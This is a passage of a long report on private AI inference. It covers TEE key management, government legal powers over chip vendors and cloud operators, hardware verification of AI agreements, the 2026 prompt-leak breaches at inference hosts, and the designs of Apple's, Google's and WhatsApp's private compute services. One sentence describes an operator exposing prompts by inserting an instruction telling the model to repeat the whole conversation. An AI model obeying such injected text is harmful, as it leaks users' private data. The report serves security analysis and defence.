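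Concentration also spreads each mistake to more machines. RMPocalypse and the microcode flaw each affected several generations of AMD processors. Separate root keys limit some of the damage, because a thief with the root key for one processor line could not certify chips from most of the others. But AMD's Siena processors use the same root keys as its Genoa line, and one AMD service issues the certificates for all the lines.

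A stolen root key would be the hardest failure to recover from. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and its legitimate customers got new ones elsewhere, but the owner of an AMD server has no other authority to turn to. AMD also ties the public half of the root key to each chip, so processors already in use might not be able to switch to a new root. Clients would then have to reject every server in that line or continue to accept reports that a thief could forge.

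Operators could not replace the hardware quickly, because an AMD processor doesn't fit an Intel motherboard and no other supplier could soon make up for the loss of NVIDIA's GPUs.

Blocking a single compromised chip can also be difficult. AMD publishes a revocation list, but standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and all of AMD's chip certificates have the serial number zero. AMD can use the list to revoke an intermediate key, along with every chip certified under it, but not a single chip. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for that chip, but an attacker could keep using an old one for up to seven years. A careful client therefore needs its own list of chips to reject.

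Concentrating trust in a few chip vendors probably reduces the danger from ordinary flaws, because researchers find more of them and one update can fix many machines, but it makes a failure at the root of trust much worse. A hospital mainly worried about stolen passwords can reasonably accept that trade-off. A defence ministry has more reason to worry about the rare failure, since it has enemies who could cause it.

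### What an open design can show

Some companies have responded to these concerns by publishing parts of their designs. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, which checks firmware and protects keys. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block of circuitry that does similar work inside a larger chip such as a CPU or GPU. Gloria Z notes that open designs have already reached commercial products such as Chromebooks, and argues that security components shared by parties who distrust one another tend to become public goods, as encryption methods and operating-system kernels have.

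Anyone can examine how an open component checks a signature. If AMD had published its microcode check, outsiders might have questioned the choice of AES-CMAC as a hash function years earlier. But because AMD and NVIDIA share the open component Caliptra, a flaw in it could affect both at the same time.

Both designs cover only a small part of a server. Caliptra can measure a GPU's firmware, but the firewall around the GPU's memory is still NVIDIA's closed design. An open root of trust would not have fixed the weaknesses in memory encryption behind TEE.fail and DDRop, or the weaknesses in memory routing behind Fabricked and Mior.

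Even when a chip's design is published, somebody still has to certify the keys. A chip maker that uses Caliptra still puts a secret into each chip and certifies the identity derived from it. The server's owner can add a second secret later, so a thief with a copy of the factory's secrets cannot reproduce every key. This reduces dependence on the factory but increases dependence on the owner, who in a cloud is usually the operator.

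Gloria Z mentions another option, physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that derive a secret from tiny accidental differences between chips. The vendor does not have to write a secret into the chip or keep a copy, so these circuits would help against the theft of stored secrets like those AMD appears to have. But somebody still has to certify that a public key came from a genuine chip, and that party could also certify a key from a fake one.

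A published design also cannot show what the foundry made. Yang, Hicks and colleagues added a trojan to the finished layout of the OR1200, even though its design was open source. An open design would help an inspector check a chip under a microscope only if the maker also published the final layout. A company that puts an open block inside a commercial GPU has a strong reason to keep the rest of the layout secret. The factory could let an auditor in, but as Gloria Z points out, users would then have to trust the auditor.

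## What governments can demand of vendors and cloud operators

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple and Google are all headquartered in Santa Clara County, California, so the US government can serve legal orders on all five. A government that wants to read a prompt has four kinds of power. It can order an operator to hand over data the operator already holds, order the operator to change its system so that it can hand data over, order or persuade a vendor to weaken a product or sign something, or act in secret without the company's involvement. A TEE protects well against some of these and hardly at all against others.

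| Power | Main law or documented case | Would a TEE help? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand data the operator holds | US CLOUD Act; section 702 of FISA | Yes, unless the service keeps its own readable copy |
| Demand a change to the system | British notice to Apple | Partly, if clients accept only audited software |
| Make a vendor weaken or sign something | Crypto AG; the FBI's 2016 demand to Apple | No |
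| Act without the company | Taps on Google's internal links; theft of a Microsoft signing key | Against taps, yes; against stolen vendor keys, no |

### Handing over what the operator holds

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and computing services to disclose customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States (PolicyRisk, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*). Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the test is whether the provider controls the data, rather than where the data is stored. If a hospital in Lyon uses an American company's servers in Frankfurt, a US warrant can reach whatever data the company controls there. The company can ask a court to modify or cancel certain orders that conflict with another country's law.

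The Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt the data it holds. The US Department of Justice called it "encryption neutral" in a 2019 white paper. An operator that holds only a CVM's ciphertext can therefore hand over only ciphertext.

A TEE does not protect any prompts that the model provider has saved in a chat history it can read. Account details and connection records usually stay outside the TEE too. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it described as the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data.

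Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then choose targets without a separate court order for each. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A doctor in Lyon is unlikely to be one of them, but the agencies also collect what other people write to a target. Deleting prompts quickly gives less protection against a section 702 directive than against a warrant for stored data, because the directive can cover communications as they arrive.

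In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that the agencies can direct to help under section 702. It added any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). A company that runs a data-centre building but has no password for the servers could fit this description. It would have the physical access that an interposer attack needs, although no public case shows the government using section 702 to get help with such an attack.

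Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that directives issued before then remain in force until they expire, and that a court can still hold a company in contempt for ignoring one. The existing court approval lasts until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In late November Congress was still arguing about renewal. Without renewal, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Reformers want officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, but that requirement would not protect the doctor in Lyon.

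### Ordering a change to the system

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a technical capability notice requiring a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The best-known notice went to Apple and concerned iCloud. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the stored data even when a court orders it to.

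Apple withdrew that option for British users in February 2025 and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

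On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that should take place in the first half of 2027, Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. A government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. Users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection two days after the ruling, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

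Official confirmation of the notice took almost two years, even though newspapers had reported it and the US president had discussed it in public. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but not Congress. Users of a smaller AI company might never hear about a similar notice.

If a government ordered a hospital's AI provider to hand over prompts, and the service ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the provider could not simply copy them from the server's memory. It would have to add code to the inference program, which would change the program's measurement, the cryptographic fingerprint that clients check. A client that accepts only published and audited versions would reject the altered program, unless the auditors missed the new code. If the program is closed-source, the provider could publish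 the new measurement as a routine update, and the hospital would have no reason to object.

The provider could also comply by withdrawing the protection, as Apple did. The hospital could at least see that and stop sending notes. No public case has tested how much a notice can demand of an AI service built on TEEs.

### China's duty to cooperate

China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, does not separate these powers. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that cooperation. Huawei's lawyers have argued that this does not oblige a company to install a backdoor, a hidden way into a product. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who translates Chinese law, argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that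 the law's wording matters less than how few limits there are on the state's power over companies.

Daum's point is persuasive for anyone deciding whether to trust a Chinese chip. A Chinese company that wanted to refuse a government demand would have little chance of fighting the state in public, as Apple has done. A TEE whose keys come from Huawei would protect a prompt from an ordinary administrator but offer little assurance against the Chinese state.

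A separate Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, requires makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. AMD took three to four months to release its first fixes for Fabricked. A government with such a rule would know about a flaw like this for nearly all of that time and could exploit it without asking the vendor to create one.

### Making a vendor sign or weaken something

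In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino mass shooting attackers. The FBI wanted a version of the phone's operating system without the limits on guessing the passcode. It needed Apple's help because the phone accepted only software signed by Apple. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the following month after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to sign such software.

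AMD's security processor also runs only firmware that AMD has signed. If AMD signed a malicious version with the newest version number, a server could run it and still produce attestation reports that pass a client's checks. A government would need AMD's signature and a way to load the firmware. It might be able to order the cloud operator to load it.

Governments can persuade vendors to cooperate without legally compelling them. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a random-number generator the default in one of its products. The NSA had promoted the generator, and cryptographers had already shown that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. RSA denied knowingly building in a backdoor.

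The Swiss company Crypto AG is the clearest case of a compromised vendor. It made cipher machines that governments used to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Greg Miller, The Washington Post, 2020) draws on the CIA's internal history of the operation.

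NSA cryptographers helped design the machines, which encrypted a message by combining it with a long stream of random-looking characters. In the rigged versions, the stream repeated itself often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. Friendly governments could get secure models while others paid for weak ones. More than 120 countries bought from the company, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines.

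Very few employees knew who owned the company. Some engineers noticed that the algorithms were weak and tried to improve them, but managers found reasons to reject or withdraw the stronger versions. Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the operation. The BND sold its share soon afterwards, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

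The Crypto AG operation would be harder to repeat with a modern server processor, because the processor's maker uses published ciphers that outsiders can test, while Crypto AG's customers had to accept the company's secret algorithms. But customers still can't read NVIDIA's firmware or most of a processor's design. The operation also needed only a few cooperative managers who could approve a weak design and explain away their colleagues' objections.

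### Acting without the company

Instead of asking a company for access, a state can intercept equipment in transit or break into the company's network. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres, where it travelled unencrypted. Google's encryption of its internal traffic defeats this kind of tap, as would encryption from the user's device to a TEE.

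Stealing a signing key is a more serious threat to a service that relies on attestation. In 2023 hackers whom a US government review board linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials. They read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. Although Microsoft is one of the world's best-resourced software companies, a customer, the US State Department, noticed the intrusion first. The board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. An attacker who stole a chip vendor's key could forge attestations in much the same way.

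### The few states that matter

The United States can use all four powers on the main companies behind protected AI inference, which are headquartered there. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are also based there. US pressure on several vendors at once is therefore a realistic example of the shared event that dominated the earlier risk calculation.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips for AMD, NVIDIA and Apple. Samsung, in South Korea, is the other leading foundry outside the United States. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments could in principle pressure these foundries, but altering a chip's masks is a much slower and less certain way to obtain a user's prompt than ordering a cloud company to provide it. China's government can reach users of Chinese services through the country's own chip designers, foundries and clouds, but it has no comparable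 legal power over the companies in Santa Clara County.

The US government also owns part of Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly in place of grants that Congress had already funded. The government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. This is very different from the CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG, and nothing public suggests that the government has used its shares to influence Intel's security features. Washington could already pressure Intel through contracts, export licences and court orders, so the main effect of the shareholding is to make it harder for Intel to persuade foreign governments that it is independent.

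### The NVIDIA backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

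NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building remote controls into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

The US proposal behind the dispute was the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, but objects that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled visit.

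A location check could time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because a congested network could have delayed it. A fast answer could be faked by someone who has a copy of the chip's key and answers from a machine near the server.

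The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not confirm this. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that by 8 December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

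A signed answer to a timing challenge reveals roughly where a chip is, but not the prompts it processes. It would also give the hospital evidence of the chip's location, which ordinary attestation reports lack. A remote shut-off would be much more dangerous, since anyone who gained control of it could disable other people's machines. China's suspicion is still understandable, because a customer in Shanghai cannot inspect the closed firmware that would carry out the location check, or be sure that a later signed update would not add other functions.

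### Would a backdoor ruin a vendor's sales?

Vendors often argue that no government would compel a backdoor, because foreign customers would stop buying. China's response to NVIDIA's H20 chip gives this argument some support. In August 2025, according to Bloomberg, Chinese authorities urged local companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. They acted on suspicion, although China also wanted to promote its own chips. NVIDIA would probably lose much of its foreign market if a US law openly required it to let the government read data on exported GPUs.

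Crypto AG's history weakens this argument, because its backdoor was secret and the company kept selling for decades. Even public suspicion did limited damage. After the story of Bühler, a salesman imprisoned by Iran, came out in the 1990s, about half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, according to Miller. Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

Crypto AG's owners valued the intelligence more than the profits, whereas NVIDIA's shareholders would lose an enormous amount if customers discovered a backdoor. A large listed company also has more employees who might reveal one and more outside researchers examining its products. These differences make a secret arrangement less likely, but they would not stop a spy inside the company or a thief who stole its keys.

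Fear of lost sales is therefore a good reason to doubt that a government will openly order a general backdoor, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will secretly order a narrow one, such as a signed firmware image for a single server. Customers can also punish a vendor only if they can buy elsewhere, and buyers of large AI systems have few alternatives. The Soviet Union and China, the most dangerous targets, protected themselves by never buying from Crypto AG.

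### Sovereign clouds in Europe

European governments have mostly focused on cloud operators. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement, though he said this had not happened. France's SecNumCloud certification requires legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the European Union.

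The European Commission proposed wider rules in June 2026. Its Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty, with standards that no US provider can legally meet, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). This barrier presumably applies only to the stricter levels, because a progress report by the EU's member states says the proposal should keep most of the market open to like-minded partners. The member states aim to adopt the act in the last quarter of 2027.

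EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) describes a memo, seen by Reuters, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats on 23 November 2026 to defend the CLOUD Act against foreign criticism and wrote that it "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". That distinction is reasonable for criminal cases, where an American judge has to approve a warrant for the content of messages and the company can contest it. But Section 702, the more relevant law for a ministry worried about espionage, gives a foreign target much less protection.

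The other objection is cost. A study for an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta put the cost of the EU proposal at €115 billion over a decade, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026). That estimate is better treated as advocacy, because the companies that paid for it would lose business under the rules.

A sovereign cloud changes which government can give orders to the operator. If the hospital in Lyon moves to a French company with no American parent, US authorities have no obvious recipient for a warrant, but French authorities can still make demands under French law. The French company's technicians guard the servers, which helps where chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

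A European-owned cloud operator would still almost certainly buy its processors from Intel or AMD and its GPUs from NVIDIA, and European ownership gives no protection against a compromised signing key in California. The EU rules would deal reasonably well with legal orders to the operator but do little to limit the vendor's power over the hardware. Only a European processor with its own certificate authority would change that, and a European design made in Taiwan would still depend on a foreign factory.

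### Rival states checking each other's data centres

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how they train or use certain AI models, and each wanted to check the other's data centres. Through attestation, a chip could report which program it runs without revealing the model or its users' prompts. But China would have no reason to believe a report signed with an NVIDIA key if it thought the US government could obtain that key. The United States would distrust a report from a Huawei chip for the same reason.

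Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead, while the host wants to hide the warhead's design. The measuring device must therefore reveal only a yes or no. The host worries that the inspector's device contains a transmitter, and the inspector worries that the host's device always shows yes.

One remedy is for both sides to agree on a design, build many copies and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose someone has altered 10 of 100 devices and the inspectors dismantle 20, always recognising an altered one. The chance that they find at least one is

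1 − C(90, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.90,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* devices from *n*. If only one device is altered, the chance falls to 20%. Sampling also cannot reveal a flaw that both sides overlooked in the common design.

Simpler hardware is also easier to verify. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a measuring device around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, large enough to inspect under a microscope, and its makers could not have anticipated its use in arms control. A modern AI accelerator offers neither advantage. A simple chip cannot run a large model, but it might check signatures or record traffic beside an accelerator that neither side fully trusts.

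In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in the AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attacks. The people-based methods have the advantage that a compromised chip cannot forge a whistleblower's testimony.

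The two states could also each install a monitor and accept a result only when both monitors agree. Anyone trying to hide a violation would then have to corrupt both. But a second monitor makes secrecy harder to protect, because either one could leak what it sees. The host could route every outgoing message through equipment it controls and inspect it before release, but a monitor could still hide information in the timing or choice of its messages.

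An agreement meant to reassure governments about each other's AI systems could put a foreign state's monitoring hardware beside servers that process medical notes, exposing users' prompts and other data to risk. The safest monitor for those users would measure only power consumption or the volume of traffic between machines and have no access to plaintext, but it would give inspectors weaker evidence about which model was running.

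## What private AI services claim and how they guard their hardware

The hospital cannot inspect a data centre or read NVIDIA's firmware, so it has to judge an AI service largely by what the company publishes about it. Some companies promise not to keep prompts, which is a claim about their conduct, while others say their engineering prevents them from reading prompts at all. Both kinds of claim failed publicly in November 2026.

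### Promises not to keep prompts

Zero data retention (ZDR) is the usual name for a contractual promise to discard a prompt once the model has answered it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) tells eligible business customers that the company "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed". Without such an agreement, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it, according to Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data*.

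Zero data retention (ZDR) limits how much data a breach exposes, if the company keeps its promise. An attacker with one day of access gets about a month of prompts from a company that keeps 30-day logs, but only that day's prompts from a company that keeps none. A company without logs also has no stored prompts to hand over under a court order. But ZDR doesn't change where prompts are readable while the model processes them.

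Companies also define zero data retention (ZDR) differently. OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many companies that host AI models, defines it as no "routine storage" after processing. According to its documentation, a cache in the server's memory does not count as retention, so a host can keep the repeated part of a prompt in memory between requests and still qualify. On an ordinary server, an administrator could read that cache.

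The security company Dragos tested whether hosts kept such promises. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. An ordinary model has no reason to log in to Amazon, so any use of a key meant someone had read the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings.

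*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys in them within hours. They almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which were passing through the same servers. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, reports that some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting.

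Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, the cheapest seller wins each request, and sellers could read customers' prompts by turning on logging. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. Separately, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked as private. The AI company MiniMax said, in response to OpenRouter's findings, that its security system had saved links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. It has since disabled the system on those routes and deleted the links.

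OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that it took some of these steps as a precaution and that nobody had broken into OpenRouter itself. A similar failure occurred under a direct contract. According to Kang's *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026), the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a ZDR commitment.

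Dragos could not detect anyone who copied the prompts without using the bait keys, so three breaches is a minimum. The test is less useful for estimating how often any one prompt leaks, because Dragos chose which services to test and has not named the breached companies. But it shows that thieves were collecting prompts in bulk from AI hosts for months, using ordinary intrusions.

### Break-ins at services that use TEEs

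Phala, one company caught up in these events, sells only inference that runs inside TEEs. OpenRouter has not named the providers it removed, but Andrew Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala was apparently one of them. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. Users who reached Phala through OpenRouter depended on one of the two companies to notice that the protection was off.

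NEAR AI had its TEE protection switched on when an attacker exploited SGLang, the open-source program it used to serve its models, between 6 and 8 November. SGLang had an administrative function for updating a model's weights, which could turn incoming data into running code. NEAR AI had never set a password for this function, and a bug in the company's own proxy let an outside request reach it. The TEE protected SGLang only from the rest of the machine, and the attacker sent commands to SGLang directly. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode.

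Attestation would not have revealed the problem, since the measurement matched the software NEAR AI had meant to run. teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had been reviewing NEAR AI's published software since July. Its reviewers noticed the missing password in August but overlooked the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

The reseller Venice had a different problem, in how it handled the keys used to encrypt replies. A user's device encrypts the prompt to the TEE and includes a public key for the TEE to encrypt the reply with. Venice's format sends this key unencrypted, and Venice's own server rewrites it on every request. Someone inside Venice could substitute their own key, read the reply, encrypt it again and pass it on. KTibow, the researcher who reported the flaw, added that Venice or Phala could also expose the prompt by inserting an instruction telling the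 model to repeat the whole conversation.

Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. He knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack, the toolkit that both Phala and NEAR AI use. Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure, such as verification that passed even though the server ran the wrong model.

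These services are small. Miller estimates that the providers using TEEs together handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic, so their security record may not apply to companies with large security teams. But the break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI, unlike the interposer attacks, happened on production services.

### Apple's own servers

Apple claims that nobody but the user can access the data a device sends to Private Cloud Compute, "not even Apple". Apple's 2024 technical description supports this claim with five requirements. The servers must delete a request's data after answering, and the system must enforce its guarantees by technical means. Staff must have no special access to a running server, attackers must not be able to pick out one user's requests, and outsiders must be able to check the software.

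Apple inspects its servers unusually thoroughly for tampering that occurs before delivery. Its staff photograph each server's components at high resolution, then seal the machine and arm a switch that detects if it is opened. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again and compare records from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's keys only after these checks are complete.

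Memory-bus attacks may also be harder on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple's Mac processors share a package with their memory, and if the servers use the same design, they have no memory socket for an interposer. No published experiment has tested this.

To let outsiders check the software, Apple adds the measurement of every production version to a public log. The log is append-only. Each new state includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so removing one would change a value that others have already recorded. An iPhone will not send a request to a server whose measurement is missing from the log. Apple also publishes the software images within 90 days of logging their measurements.

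If a government secretly ordered Apple to run a version of its server software that copied prompts, Apple would have to record that version's measurement in the log before phones would use it. Researchers might wait up to 90 days for the software image and then miss the added code, but they would have lasting evidence to examine.

The weakness of this arrangement is that Apple certifies the chips, runs the servers, and also writes the iPhone software that carries out the checks.

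### The extension to Google's cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. The service had previously run only on Apple's chips in Apple's own infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. NVIDIA says the new servers use its Blackwell GPUs to run models that Apple and Google jointly built using technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud* quotes Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, as saying that the five requirements "remain exactly the same".

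The requirements may be the same, but the companies that have to meet them are not.

| What the user relies on | Apple's data centres | Google's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and its attestation key | Apple | Intel |
| AI processor | Apple | NVIDIA |
| Security chip for the host | Apple | Google (Titan) |
| Host software | Apple | Apple and Google |
| Inference software and public log | Apple | Apple |
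| Guards and technicians | Apple | Google |

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the design as three layers of hardware trust, in which NVIDIA protects the GPU, Intel TDX protects the CPU, and Titan sits underneath as the root of trust. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built the serving platform together. According to Google Cloud, the platform includes a host software stack that the two companies developed as open source.

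A published host stack is a useful addition to TDX because an ordinary TDX report does not identify the hypervisor, and DDRop needs control of the hypervisor as well as an interposer. If Titan measures the host software and the client checks the result, a technician who fits an interposer must also defeat Titan or find a bug in approved software. An attacker with only an extracted Intel key, as in TEE.fail, would also lack Google's part of the evidence.

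Because Google both makes Titan and employs the technicians, the extra layer protects better against a rogue employee or an intruder than against Google itself.

Using the earlier illustrative figure of a 2% yearly chance of failure per company, relying on Apple alone gives a yearly risk of 2%. If a failure at any one of Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA could expose prompts, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. This estimate is too high where two layers check the same thing, because an attacker has to defeat both, but the GPU and CPU do not back each other up in this way.

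### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a private AI service in November 2025 for features on Pixel phones and promised that "not even Google" can access the data. The models run on Google's TPU chips, while other parts of the service run in TEEs on AMD processors. The phone checks the front-end server's attestation before it sends anything, and the servers inside the system then check one another. Staff have no remote command line on the TPU machines.

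The British security company NCC Group reviewed the system before launch. It found flaws in the attestation code that could have allowed denial of service and some attacks on the protocol, and Google said it was working to fix these flaws. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

This exception contradicts the plain meaning of Google's promise. NCC Group's conclusion supports a claim that individual employees cannot read prompts, but not that Google cannot, because Google designs the TPU, certifies the software and guards the building. The CPU comes from an outside party, AMD, but the recent attacks on SEV-SNP are most useful to an operator that controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, and Google controls both.

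In September 2026 Google added stored memory to the service. An intruder in a system that deletes everything after each reply collects only the requests that arrive during the break-in, but stored memory can contain things the user said months earlier. If each phone holds the key to its user's memory and releases it for one session at a time, an intruder can read the memories of people who use the service that day. If the TEE can obtain everyone's keys by itself, one compromised TEE could also expose the memories of people who have not used the service for weeks.

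### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, needed a way to summarise them without seeing them. Meta's system, Private Processing, sends the chosen messages to protected virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Meta promises that nobody outside the conversation can read them, "not even Meta or WhatsApp".

Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the system before launch and later published the results. It reported 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, and said that Meta had patched the ones that broke the privacy model. (Later researchers found that an attacker with a stolen key could still relay a genuine report.)

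One of the flaws was that the phone did not require proof that an attestation report was new. An attacker who briefly compromised a server could save its report and the matching encryption key, then impersonate that server long after Meta had repaired it. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in the report.

Another flaw let the server give different users different keys. A phone encrypts its request to a public key that it gets from the service. If Meta's server gave one user a unique key, Meta could identify that user's requests by the key, even if they carried no name or address. The remedy is to make sure every phone receives the same key, for example by having phones fetch it from an independent company or check it against a public log.

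The auditors also found a real case of the unmeasured settings file described earlier. The host passed environment variables (short text settings) to the protected machine after the measurement. One of these variables tells Linux to load extra code into a program as it starts. A malicious host could therefore have added its own code to the program that handled messages, and the attestation report would have looked normal.

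### Builds that outsiders can reproduce

Trail of Bits also noted that outsiders could not reproduce the software in WhatsApp's system from its source code, a problem that affects many services. A measurement identifies a finished program, which consists of machine instructions. Auditors would much rather read the source code, but then they need to know that the finished program was built from it.

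Users usually cannot check that a program's fingerprint matches its published code by compiling the code themselves. Compilers often insert the date, a folder name or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Any one of these differences changes the fingerprint, even if the programs behave identically. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes the compiler's version, the dates and the order of the files so that anyone who follows the instructions gets exactly the same program.

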